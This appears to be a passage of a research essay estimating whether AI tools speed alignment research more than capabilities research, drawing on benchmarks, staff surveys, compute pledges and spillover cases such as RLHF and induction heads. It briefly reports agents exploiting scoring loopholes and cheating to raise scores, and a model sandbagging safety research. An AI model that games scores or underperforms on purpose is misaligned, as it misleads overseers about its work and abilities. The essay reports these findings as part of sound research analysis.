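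The agents started with very basic code and no internet access. Zhou and colleagues compared their results with established human-built systems on the same hardware. Claude Opus 5.5, working through Claude Code, matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks. Its combined score was 1.25, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60.

That result is impressive, but the human-built systems had a disadvantage. Most of them are designed for many users and many kinds of work, while each agent could design its system for one task on one set of machines. Engineers with the same freedom might also have beaten the standard system. In Anthropic's second experiment, too, the people whose work was used for comparison didn't get to adapt it to the score.

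Figures from inside a company are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Opus 5.5 did very well at a task of the latter kind in *Singularity-Bench*, where it could start from scratch and had a single score to improve. At OpenAI, the agents' code also has to fit into the company's existing systems.

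Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If researchers learned to choose tasks that suit the agents, the success rate would rise even without better models.

### How much of the work is new

Agents mostly succeed at capabilities tasks by combining known techniques. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) analyzed 252 solutions to AI development tasks, each the best of a model's three attempts. The largest group, 44%, added several established improvements to a standard approach. Only three contained a new approach that held up under checking, and none of those came from the strongest models. When agents departed from standard techniques, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a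 valid new approach.

The AI company Prime Intellect found much the same when it had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than other models because they chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and drew better conclusions from noisy results. But no agent produced a fundamentally new method.

Alignment agents behave similarly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy followed one published approach, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking used the same general kind of training. When they required more novelty, the agents produced more novel methods that scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In Petri audits, though, the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

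Combining known techniques can still be very useful. A company that combines ten familiar improvements to train models more cheaply has made real progress, and so has one that makes a model less deceptive in the same way. Being able only to combine known techniques would be a more serious limit if Soares is right that alignment research mainly needs a new framework.

Agents also misread their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examines records of earlier runs, including 310 experiments on training a small language model faster. Only 16% of the results that agents took for improvements really beat the previous best, but later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. A capabilities team should discover such an error when the model trains no faster, but safety researchers may not discover a similar error until after a model's release.

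### The same loop in both fields

Wen and colleagues had agents train Qwen3-4B-Base to learn from a weak teacher, which is a problem in alignment. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of four agents started from the same model and spent 104 hours trying to raise its score on a set of capability tests. In both studies, the agents repeatedly proposed changes, trained the model and looked at the score. The researchers kept some tests back to check whether the improvement was real.

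The clearest successes in both fields are therefore on number-go-up tasks. As Cotton-Barratt argued, such tasks need almost the same abilities in either field, so better agents should raise both *s* and *c*. Anthropic's experiments are evidence that *s* is high for this part of safety research, but they don't show that the speed-up ratio is above 1.

Safety research does have one advantage in these examples, which is that each attempt takes less computing. Chen and colleagues' agents made about 150 attempts at each failure, each taking half an hour on one chip, so training took about 75 chip-hours per failure. The four agents in *Athanor* had eight chips each for 104 hours, or 3,328 chip-hours in all. The two projects had different aims, and the first figure leaves out the computing used for scoring and for the agents themselves, but the difference fits the view that safety researchers can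 use a large supply of AI labour with relatively few chips, at least while short experiments on small models are informative.

### The acceleration in pretraining

Benchmarks measure what agents can do, but *c* depends on how much faster capabilities actually advance. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its successive base models predict text, measured by log-perplexity. This is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would score 0.69.

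Progress has been uneven. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but improved hugely between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the measure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

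This measure does not show that *c* is 7, because it leaves out post-training and teaching models to reason, which produced nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. The recent pace looks especially fast because it is compared with a period when pretraining barely advanced. The test text was also small, and the older models divided text into pieces differently, which can change the score. thezvi doubts that such problems explain the whole pattern.

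Small changes in log-perplexity may matter a great deal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once their log-perplexity reached about 0.76. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on the same test. In natural logarithms, going from 0.819 to 0.76 means raising the typical probability of the right continuation from about 44% to 47%. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account but points out that many other things were improving at the same time, so better prediction may not have caused the mathematical results.

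OpenAI's researchers attribute only part of the recent progress to AI. According to Infobae, those who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas and said that models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea alone but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

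These accounts suggest that AI sped up pretraining mainly by implementing people's ideas, and that by late 2026 it had begun to contribute to the ideas too. They don't show how much of the acceleration would have happened without AI. More computing power and better data could also have contributed. On the other hand, someone who used AI to test an idea in a week instead of a month might still count the idea as entirely human.

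METR's study of Anthropic provides a more useful estimate of *c*. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, the tools multiplied the pace by between 1.5 and 2. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives about 1.15 to 3.

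This figure is *c* relative to the tools of 2024 and 2025, which already gave some help, so *c* relative to no tools would be higher. It also describes only one company. But it is an estimate of how fast capabilities advance, so it is much closer than a benchmark score to the *c* in the speed-up ratio.

Estimating *s* in a similar way would require a measure of safety progress that stays comparable over several years. The benchmarks in Anthropic's second experiment would be hard to use for this because Chen and colleagues had to choose them to suit particular models, and the benchmarks become too easy as models improve.

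### Questions without a score

The agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

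One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. Some of the researchers who posed it worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The other question was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Neither question is mainly about making models more capable, and the first is close to alignment research, so the result is evidence about automating research in general, including safety research.

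Both papers failed, with reviewers scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in for only a few problems, such as a bug in the agent software. The agents began with hypotheses much like the human authors', but gave up on them after small, weak experiments and settled for less interesting conclusions. The agent working on tables tried a few possible warning signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

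The agents stopped exploring early, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The one working on personas planned to spend 42 hours exploring several methods, but chose one after five hours because it gave some positive results. The agents could ask other AIs to review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents needed to rethink the research, but they added caveats to their claims instead.

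These failures are quite different from those in Anthropic's experiments, where agents with a score tried to raise it by any means, including cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents readily dropped attractive claims that the evidence didn't support. But the agents lacked a sense of when an experiment was good enough to settle a question and when to start again.

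The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that found methods for reducing all ten alignment failures. The underlying model therefore can't explain the difference in results, although the software around it was different. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have also come out since. Before the study, most of the collaborators who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. That prediction was wrong, so the agents' current failures of judgement may not be a good guide to what agents can do a year from now.

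Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score. The speed-up ratio depends heavily on this. Suppose agents make scored work ten times as fast and don't speed up the rest. If scored work takes up 60% of capabilities research and 30% of safety research (both percentages are invented), *c* is about 2.2 and *s* about 1.4, for a ratio of 0.63. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1. Agents could therefore do equally well on scored tasks in both fields and still speed up capabilities research more, because more of it is scored work.

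### Tests of agents on safety research

Interpretability tasks fall between these extremes, since they can be scored but still require an agent to interpret evidence. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. In each of the 20 tasks, the agent receives a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and must find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 candidates.

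The agent writes short texts, checks which features respond to them and uses the results to write better texts. To find a feature for Portuguese, it might compare Portuguese sentences with English sentences about Portugal, because otherwise it could choose a feature that responds to the subject and not the language. Tan and colleagues then compare the feature it chooses with one that human experts selected.

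They score the choice in three ways. The first is how strongly the feature responds to the concept compared with all the other features, measured relative to the experts' choice. The second is how well it separates texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. The third is whether strengthening the feature inside the model moves the model's output towards the concept.

| Measure | Experts' features | Best agent on that measure |
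|---|---|---|
| Strength of response | 100 | 75.35 |
| Separation from other texts | 98.92 | 92.91 |
| Effect on the model's output | 57.75 | 31.47 |
| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that correlates with a concept, but much worse at finding one that changes what the model does. The second ability is more useful for safety, because stopping a model from deceiving people requires finding what produces the deception. The agents often designed sensible comparisons and then misread the measurements, much as the agents in *Open-Endedness Bench* saw improvements that weren't there.

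These scores can't be fairly compared with Opus 5.5's success on all six development tasks, so they don't show that agents are better at capabilities research. Tan and colleagues published two months earlier and tested older models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The human standards also differ. Zhou and colleagues used general systems that an agent could beat by specialising, while Tan and colleagues used features that experts had chosen specifically for the concepts in the test. To compare the fields properly, researchers would need to give the same agents tasks from both, with human researchers of similar skill working under the same limits.

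The agents' scores also rose with the general ability of the underlying models. Across the models with both figures, the rank correlation between the interpretability score and an index of general capability was 0.80, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. So a company that improves its models for other reasons will probably get better interpretability agents too. This makes it less likely that safety research will fall far behind, but it also means that *s* may rise mostly when *c* does.

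One benchmark of 20 similar tasks covers only a small part of safety research. frmsaul's proposed benchmark would be broader, but it would be most informative if it included work like that of Kirgis and colleagues, in which an agent must decide what would count as an answer. Such tasks need expert reviewers and take days to grade, so they are much harder to include than tasks that a program can grade.

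Sandbagging can also cause a low benchmark score. OpenAI reported it in GPT-6 Astra's safety research, and it lowers *s* but not *c*. On scored tasks, researchers may be able to detect it by comparing the model's scores with its scores on capabilities tasks that need the same skills. On open-ended questions, a deliberately weak paper could look just like the unintentional failures that Kirgis and colleagues found.

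## Who uses the tools and how much they gain

### How adoption enters the ratio

A tool that helps every user equally can speed up one field more than another if a larger share of that field's researchers use it. Suppose a share *a* of a field's researchers use a tool that makes each of them faster by *g*. If everyone's work counts equally, the field moves 1 + *a* × *g* times as fast. If *g* is 30%, and 60% of safety researchers and 20% of capabilities researchers use the tool, then *s* is 1.18, *c* is 1.06, and the speed-up ratio is about 1.11.

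This advantage disappears once 60% of capabilities researchers use the tool too, because both fields are then 18% faster and the ratio is 1. Even if every safety researcher used the tool and no capabilities researcher did, the ratio would only reach 1.3.

Once everyone has adopted the tools, any remaining difference must come from *g*. The formula assumes that late adopters gain as much as early ones. If the people with the most to gain adopt first, the formula overstates the advantage of the field that leads in adoption, because the people in the other field who haven't yet adopted the tools have less to gain.

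### Alignment researchers' work in 2022

Before coding agents existed, many alignment researchers had little use for a tool that wrote code. In March 2022, people building research tools surveyed 22 alignment researchers and found that the group spent most of its time reading, talking to colleagues, writing and brainstorming.

The share of time respondents spent coding varied widely. One interpretability researcher spent 70–75% of their time on coding and debugging. Another respondent spent half their time programming experiments and only 15% developing ideas, but thought the ideas probably had the most impact. A third respondent spent 60% of their time thinking alone. Many respondents wanted an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher to comment on drafts, and several complained that they had too much to read.

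The survey is too small and old to describe the field as it is now, but it shows why one figure for *g* can't describe all of safety research. A newer survey, due to close in September 2026, covered which open-source tools safety researchers wanted but not how much they gained from the tools they had.

Adoption has been uneven among safety researchers too. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, the interpretability researcher urged colleagues to start trying to speed up their work with agents if they hadn't already. That advice suggests some researchers still stood to gain just by adopting agents, though it doesn't indicate how many.

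### Safety and capabilities teams at Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% gain in productivity.

Anthropic also analysed 200,000 transcripts of employees using Claude Code in February and August 2025. The pretraining team used it mostly to build new features (54.6% of its use), and much of this was running extra experiments. The alignment and safety team stood out for building visual interfaces, often to display data, though this was only 7.5% of its use. The share was almost the same (7.4%) for the post-training team, whose work Wehner's forecast counts as capabilities research.

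Both fields used the same coding agent for somewhat different tasks. The percentages describe the mix of tasks within each team, so they don't show which team used Claude more. If a team doubled its use of Claude for every task, its percentages would stay the same. Anthropic also didn't publish productivity gains by team. The survey answers weren't anonymous, so employees may have felt some pressure to praise their employer's product.

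By 2026, nearly everyone at Anthropic was using the tools, so differences in adoption could no longer give safety research much of an advantage within the company. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that the true gain was somewhat lower, and again gave no figures by team.

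### From more code to more research

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, worked out what this would mean for research if the new code were as useful as the old.

In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output is *C*^β × *N*^(1−β), where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. For someone who used to spend half their time coding, that factor is about 2.8.

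Kwa found that the estimated gain changes little if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If coding had become extremely fast and extra code were also very valuable, people would have written more than eight times as much. So either coding is much faster and the extra code is worth less, or coding is only moderately faster and the extra code is worth more, and the gain is similar in both cases.

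A bigger problem is that the new code may not be as useful as the old. In METR's early trial of AI coding tools, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code gives a gain of about 2. Researchers may also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, because AI has made it easy and fun. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

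By the same formula, gains could differ widely among safety researchers. If the interpretability researcher who spent at least 70% of their time coding in 2022 now produced eight times as much code, their output would be about 4.3 times as high. For a theorist who spent a tenth of their time coding, output would be only 1.2 times as high, and a theorist probably has less use for the extra code. The average gain for the field therefore depends heavily on what share of its researchers run experiments.

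An equal gain for each researcher also doesn't mean an equal gain for each field. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of AI development depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. A 2.8-fold gain for researchers then makes AI development only about 1.8 times as fast if computing power doesn't change. This agrees with what Anthropic said in April 2026, that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress. If safety research depended more on labour, with an exponent of 0.8 (an invented figure), the same gain would give an *s* of about 2.3, which is 1.3 times the speedup in AI development.

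### Doing tasks faster and doing more valuable work

Many of these figures don't separate speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of two days, but the display may contribute very little to the project. In 2025, Anthropic employees estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The survey tried to separate AI's effect on their speed from its effect on the value of their work. METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. It also asked three questions about value, such as how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median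 answers to those were between 1.4 and 2.

If a field's progress depends on the value of the work, answers about speed overstate *g*. They could also distort the ratio. A capabilities researcher who uses the saved time to run more useful experiments gains more than a safety researcher who uses it to polish charts, even if both report the same speedup. The reverse is equally possible, and METR didn't separate the two fields.

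METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR studies the risks of advanced AI, so this might look like evidence that safety researchers gain less. But METR gives four possible explanations:

- its staff know that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and so give more accurate answers;
- they know this but correct for it too much;
- they do different tasks from the other respondents;
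- they have less freedom to move to tasks where AI helps most.

METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff estimate their own gains more accurately. If so, they may gain as much as everyone else but report less. Even if their work does benefit less from AI, METR is one organisation, and evaluating models is only part of safety research.

Differences in response rates further weaken the comparison. About 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, while a much larger share of its own staff and their contacts took part. If enthusiasts were more likely to answer an unexpected email, the figures for the emailed groups would be too high. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

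### Why self-reports mislead

METR had good reason to distrust self-reported speedups. In early 2025, it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39% longer.

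The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but it is still relevant that people who had just done the work misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Waiting for an agent may feel easier than typing, and it's hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup.

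The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work by hand. Timing the work was also difficult, because developers often did something else while an agent ran.

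A trial comparing safety and capabilities researchers would have these problems in both fields. If the errors were the same size in each, they would mostly cancel out in the ratio. For instance, if everyone reported a gain 1.5 times the true factor, *s* and *c* would both be too high, but *s*/*c* would still be right.

The answers from METR's staff suggest that safety and capabilities researchers might misjudge their gains by different amounts. Safety researchers are probably more likely to have read METR's work, so they may report smaller gains. If safety researchers reported a speedup of 1.5 times and capabilities researchers reported 2 times, the ratio of safety to capabilities gains would appear to be 0.75, even if both groups had really gained 1.5 times. A survey would therefore need to check the answers, for example by comparing them with work that other people can examine.

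### Access to unreleased models

How much a researcher gains also depends on which model they can use, and AI companies' own staff get the strongest models first. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview before the company announced it in April 2026. According to Kwa's account of Anthropic's figures, code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when the staff had this model. Better software and more practice may explain part of the increase, but outside researchers could not get the same benefit from the model.

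Lack of access to unreleased models slows safety research more than capabilities research if a larger share of safety research happens outside the leading companies, at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often find it difficult to do alignment work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. Suppose an unreleased model doubles a researcher's pace and the best public model adds 50%. If half of safety researchers have the unreleased model and the rest use the public one, the average speedup for safety research, *s*, is 1.75. If all the capabilities researchers who set the pace of progress have the unreleased model, their speedup, *c*, is 2, and the ratio of *s* to *c* is about 0.88 until the model is released.

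Safety researchers inside different companies may not gain equally either. According to a Redwood Research post, Anthropic's best internal models speed up engineering more than OpenAI's do. A reader who questioned this had found OpenAI's public models better at difficult engineering and Claude better at running for a long time without stopping. Public models alone were not enough to settle the disagreement.

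Some outsiders do get models early. The Decoder reported that OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model so that the institute could evaluate it. But testing a model for dangerous abilities for a few weeks doesn't speed up an institute's other research the way using it every day as an assistant would.

Wehner also makes a stronger proposal, that companies let safety researchers use new models before capabilities researchers do. The 2022 survey describes a similar hope of having tools ready so that alignment researchers would make disproportionate use of a much stronger model during its first six months.

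Suppose a company produces a new model every six months, each model makes research 30% faster than the last did, and safety teams get each one three months early. The ratio of the safety speedup to the capabilities speedup would be 1.3 for half of the time and 1 for the other half, or 1.15 on average. The company would have to keep its best tool from its own capabilities teams for three months at a time, which is a large sacrifice in a race with other companies. Safety researchers would also rely on each model before anyone had much experience of how it misbehaves.

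In its account of its internal use, Anthropic doesn't mention safety teams getting models first. Early access inside a company probably raises both *s* and *c* in most cases.

### Staff and computing power

AI agents need computing power to run, so a safety team with the best model but little computing power may still gain less than a capabilities team with plenty. Reserving computing power for safety therefore raises safety's gain relative to capabilities research more directly than encouraging safety researchers to use the tools.

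The best-known attempt was OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but it dissolved the team in May 2024, when about 25 members remained.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six unnamed people familiar with the OpenAI team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who all said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and teams could ask for more chips between reviews, but these people said the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike also wrote publicly when he left that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. The team still published research on using a weak model to supervise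 a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Tech Brew, summarising later reporting by the New Yorker, gives the team's actual share as around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20% for safety, and the company denied ever promising the computing power to the Superalignment team in particular. A broader definition of safety would make the pledge easier to meet, because it could include product work the company would have done anyway.

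The wording was vague in other ways too. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, which is Kwa's figure for the current pace, a fifth of its original supply is less than 1% of the total three years later, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving safety almost none of its computing power.

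A more recent case looks better for safety research. In August 2026, OpenAI paused many training and evaluation jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and said it was prioritizing safety and alignment jobs. This raises the ratio while capabilities jobs wait, partly by lowering *c*. But the priority applies to the order in which jobs restart and doesn't guarantee safety researchers any share of compute afterwards.

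OpenAI's changes that month also included a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This figure is separate from the old 20% pledge. The monitoring may make the work safer, but it doesn't give safety researchers more chips for their experiments or agents.

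It is hard to tell from public accounts how companies divide their resources between safety and capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and development in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff, but neither figure is broken down this way. *Agreements Have a Clock* only assumes a 5% share for safety, and the Superalignment team's size does not include the many people who do safety work elsewhere in a company.

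Even a full list of staff would be hard to interpret, because much of the work counts as both safety and capabilities research. A company could also raise its safety headcount by moving people from other teams, which would increase the amount of safety research without changing how much the tools help each person.

### Measuring the difference

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. The most useful ones for estimating the speed-up ratio are these:

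| Measure | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' scores on research tasks | Whether agents improve faster at safety tasks or capabilities tasks | Most existing tests cover software engineering |
| Trials with people, AI, and both together | How much AI adds to people's work in each field | Skilled participants are expensive, and their skill affects the result |
| Computing power needed for a given level of ability | How fast capabilities advance | Safety has no equally simple measure |
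| Staff surveys | Whether safety teams report larger gains than pretraining teams | People misjudge their gains |
| Automatic tracking of researchers' time | Which parts of research still take up people's time | Researchers may object to the loss of privacy |
| Distribution of computing power | How much each kind of research receives | Companies have to decide what counts as safety |

To compare the fields, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with task scores and staff surveys, because these are the easiest to collect. Trials would give better evidence but take much more effort. METR's second trial suggests that trials will become harder to run as researchers grow more dependent on AI.

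The surveys would improve if they followed METR's advice to ask about the value of people's work instead of their speed, and to ask managers or productivity specialists, who may judge more accurately than the researchers themselves. Small samples are a further problem when comparing fields, since a few enthusiasts can shift the result for a team of 25. Companies could reduce this problem by asking the same questions every few months and combining the answers from several safety teams.

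Companies may not want to publish all of this. Good test scores help them recruit and sell, but publishing how they divide their chips could reveal their plans to competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Outside organisations could estimate staff numbers and computing power from public sources.

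Industry totals would show whether safety research was getting a smaller share of the chips, but not whether a particular company had kept a promise. To check that, an outsider would need the company's own figures and a definition of safety research that the company had fixed before making the promise.

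## Whether tools and findings made for safety end up serving capabilities

Safety work can help capabilities research in three ways. Capabilities researchers can reuse a tool, for example by taking the published code for a team of alignment agents and changing the score the agents try to raise. They can also reuse a finding, such as an explanation of how a model copies text. Finally, the work can improve the underlying model, which helps everyone who uses it. The third is the hardest to prevent, because a company that has improved its model will want to sell it.

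How much harm these tools and findings do depends on whether capabilities researchers would soon have had the same thing anyway. The older cases are the easiest to judge because people have had time to see their effects.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards aligning more capable systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, so a method from safety research improved a model that millions of people used.

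*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It argued that researchers can't study how the method fails until someone has made it work, and that more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. One such proposal is debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. Christiano also thought that holding RLHF back would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated what models could do, then caught up quickly once they noticed. He guessed that this work, together with early language-model training at OpenAI, brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

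In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, judged the harm to be much greater. Habryka considered human feedback almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion in investment. Christiano found that figure unreasonable until it became clear that Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which Habryka estimated at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano could accept a 2–5% increase in that total.

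Christiano estimated that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing in part that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly into building general AI than most AI spending does. Habryka also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to training with human feedback, which implies that the method sped up powerful AI by at least four to eight weeks.

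Christiano was sure that somebody would eventually have developed training on human feedback, and thought that training on well-written sample conversations would have worked about as well for ChatGPT. Habryka replied that the only other company with its own system for human feedback was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Soon afterwards, Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". He believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method. If so, human feedback mattered a lot commercially, but this account of Sydney's training was an outsider's guess.

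Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred in model size. This damages the defence more than any of the estimates above, because safety researchers could have left human feedback to others and worked on something that suited small models in the meantime. Human feedback still gave them something to build on, but they had it years before they could do much with it.

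### Step-by-step prompting

Step-by-step prompting is a weaker example of spillover from safety. The critic of differential acceleration offers it as a warning because it looked like a harmless way to get better answers but led to reasoning models. Prompting a model this way works because its earlier output becomes part of its input, so it can build on intermediate results instead of reaching the answer in one step.

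But this wasn't mainly a safety discovery. People experimenting with GPT-3 noticed the effect, and researchers at Google tested it systematically in 2022, two years before o1. The technique takes one sentence to try, so a safety group that found it first could hardly have kept it secret for long. The case is better evidence that a small finding can advance capabilities a lot once a company trains models to exploit it.

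It also helped safety research, because a model that writes out its reasoning gives people something to monitor.

### From induction heads to H3

A clearer case comes from interpretability, where Anthropic researchers studied induction heads. These are attention heads that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. The researchers argued that this mechanism accounts for most of models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

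In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used that work to improve the state space model, an alternative to attention. Attention compares every word in a text with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model keeps a running summary instead, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the length. When a text grows from 1,000 to 8,000 words, attention needs about 64 times as much computation and a state space model about ten times as much. But state space models were worse at predicting language.

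To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks. The first was to recall the symbol that had followed a marker earlier in a sequence. Attention got this right every time, while two existing state space designs scored 36% and 7%. The second was to recall which value went with a given key, and the existing designs again did worse than attention. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs were poor at remembering what came after a particular event and at comparing distant parts of a text, so they built a new layer, H3, to do both.

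H3 solved the two tasks almost perfectly. Its perplexity on ordinary web text (lower is better) was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a standard transformer and 24.0 or more for the earlier designs. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer with a perplexity of 19.6. Larger hybrids also generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

The researchers who reused the finding were mostly at universities. They might have reached H3 without it, since the key-and-value task is older than Anthropic's work and also exposed the weakness, though less clearly. Interpretability gave them a reason to think these tasks mattered for real language.

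Magdalena Wache examined the episode in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. Wache didn't expect H3, or a successor, Hyena, whose designers also credited interpretability, to bring powerful AI much closer. But the case showed that spillover was no longer only a theoretical worry. A reader replied that earlier capabilities papers had credited interpretability too, and that none of those ideas had lasted in the best models. The same reader pointed out that few capabilities ideas of any kind last, so these failures are weak evidence that the next idea from interpretability won't be important.

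The family of designs has lasted better than Wache expected. Tri Dao, who worked on H3, later co-developed a related design called Mamba, and companies including NVIDIA and IBM have released models that mix Mamba layers with attention. Induction heads were only one influence on these designs, so interpretability research deserves at most a small part of the credit.

### Interpretability as a way to train models

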